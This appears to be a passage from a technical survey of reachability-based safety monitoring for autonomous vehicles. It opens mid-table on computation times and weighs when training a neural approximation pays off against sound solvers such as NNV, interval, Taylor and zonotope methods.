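| Car, NNV | 6 | 1 s | about 51 s | not stated |
| Car, one-step network | 6 | 1 s | about 0.5 s | not stated |
| Quadrotor, direct network | 8, of which 3 predicted | one moment, up to 10 s ahead | 0.3 ms | workstation processors |
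| F1TENTH car, refined boxes | 4 | 1 s | 9–11 ms on average | Jetson TX2 on the car |
| Turtlebot, Taylor models | 3 | 10 control steps | under 0.2 s on average | laptop |
| Model racing car, intervals | 6 | 0.6 s | about 17 ms for 1,024 plans | desktop with RTX 3090 |

### When training pays for itself

Training a network takes computing time before the first query. If preparing the network costs C seconds in total, the solver takes t_s seconds per query and the network takes t_n, the network has saved time overall after

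n = C / (t_s − t_n)

queries. Fan and colleagues do not report how long their labels took, so the following figures are only an illustration. If each label took as long as an NNV step did in the driving tests, C would be the 166 days of sequential computing estimated earlier, or 14.35 million seconds, before any time for the training itself. The network saves 10.15 seconds per step, so it recovers this cost after 1.41 million steps. A monitor that makes five checks a second with five steps each uses 25 steps a second and would reach that number after about 16 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 identical cars, it would take less than a minute.

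This comparison measures computing time, and neither program was fast enough to monitor a car in real time. At 25 steps a second, NNV would need 256 seconds of computing for each second of driving, and the network would need 2.5 seconds. To keep up, the network would need batching or less computing time per step.

A network saves less time when it replaces a faster solver. Suppose a box method takes 10 milliseconds per query and a small direct network takes 0.3 milliseconds after five minutes of training. The network makes up its training time after about 31,000 queries, or 26 minutes at 20 queries a second. But the box method already fits into a 50-millisecond cycle, so the network saves computing time that the monitor may not need and gives up the proof. If the solver is faster than the network, as the interval method may be for the car of Fan and colleagues, the network never makes up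 its training time.

### Where a network is worth having

The case for learning is strongest when the developer has a simulator but no equations, because interval and Taylor methods need equations, while Sun and Mitra's method needs only trajectories. A slow simulator strengthens the case, because the training simulations run before the drive. However, a design that simulates the central trajectory for every query still has part of that delay during the drive.

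However, a network is not always necessary when a vehicle's equations are unknown. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) describes a small car whose computer, a Jetson Nano, learns a set of possible models while driving. The computer updates the set with each new measurement, then uses zonotopes to propagate the uncertainty three steps ahead. The method needs no data collected in advance, and its test included a drive with a 2 kg load on the car. The sets are large at first, when the program has little information about the car.

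A network is also more useful when the vehicle model has many state variables, because grid methods become impossible and detailed sets become slow to compute. Boxes stay quick to compute even in six or more dimensions. When they are unsuitable, the usual reason is that they grow so large that the monitor constantly raises alarms. In that case, a network trained on tighter sets may be the only way to get both speed and few false alarms.

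Another reason to use a learned approximation is a very large number of queries or a very weak processor. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* mentions earlier work by Allen and colleagues, who approximated reachable sets with support vector machines and linear regression, both much simpler than a neural network. Their method cut execution time by four orders of magnitude and suited computers with few resources, but its guarantees were only statistical.

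A sound method is probably already fast enough for one vehicle with a bicycle model of four to six variables, a horizon of about a second and an accurately known starting state. If a planner has more candidate plans than that method can check, a network can sort them so that the sound method checks only the plan the car is about to follow. If the solver takes 10 milliseconds, this adds one short check per cycle and keeps the proof of safety. A solver that takes 10 seconds per step is too slow for this, so the monitor has to rely on the network's own guarantee.
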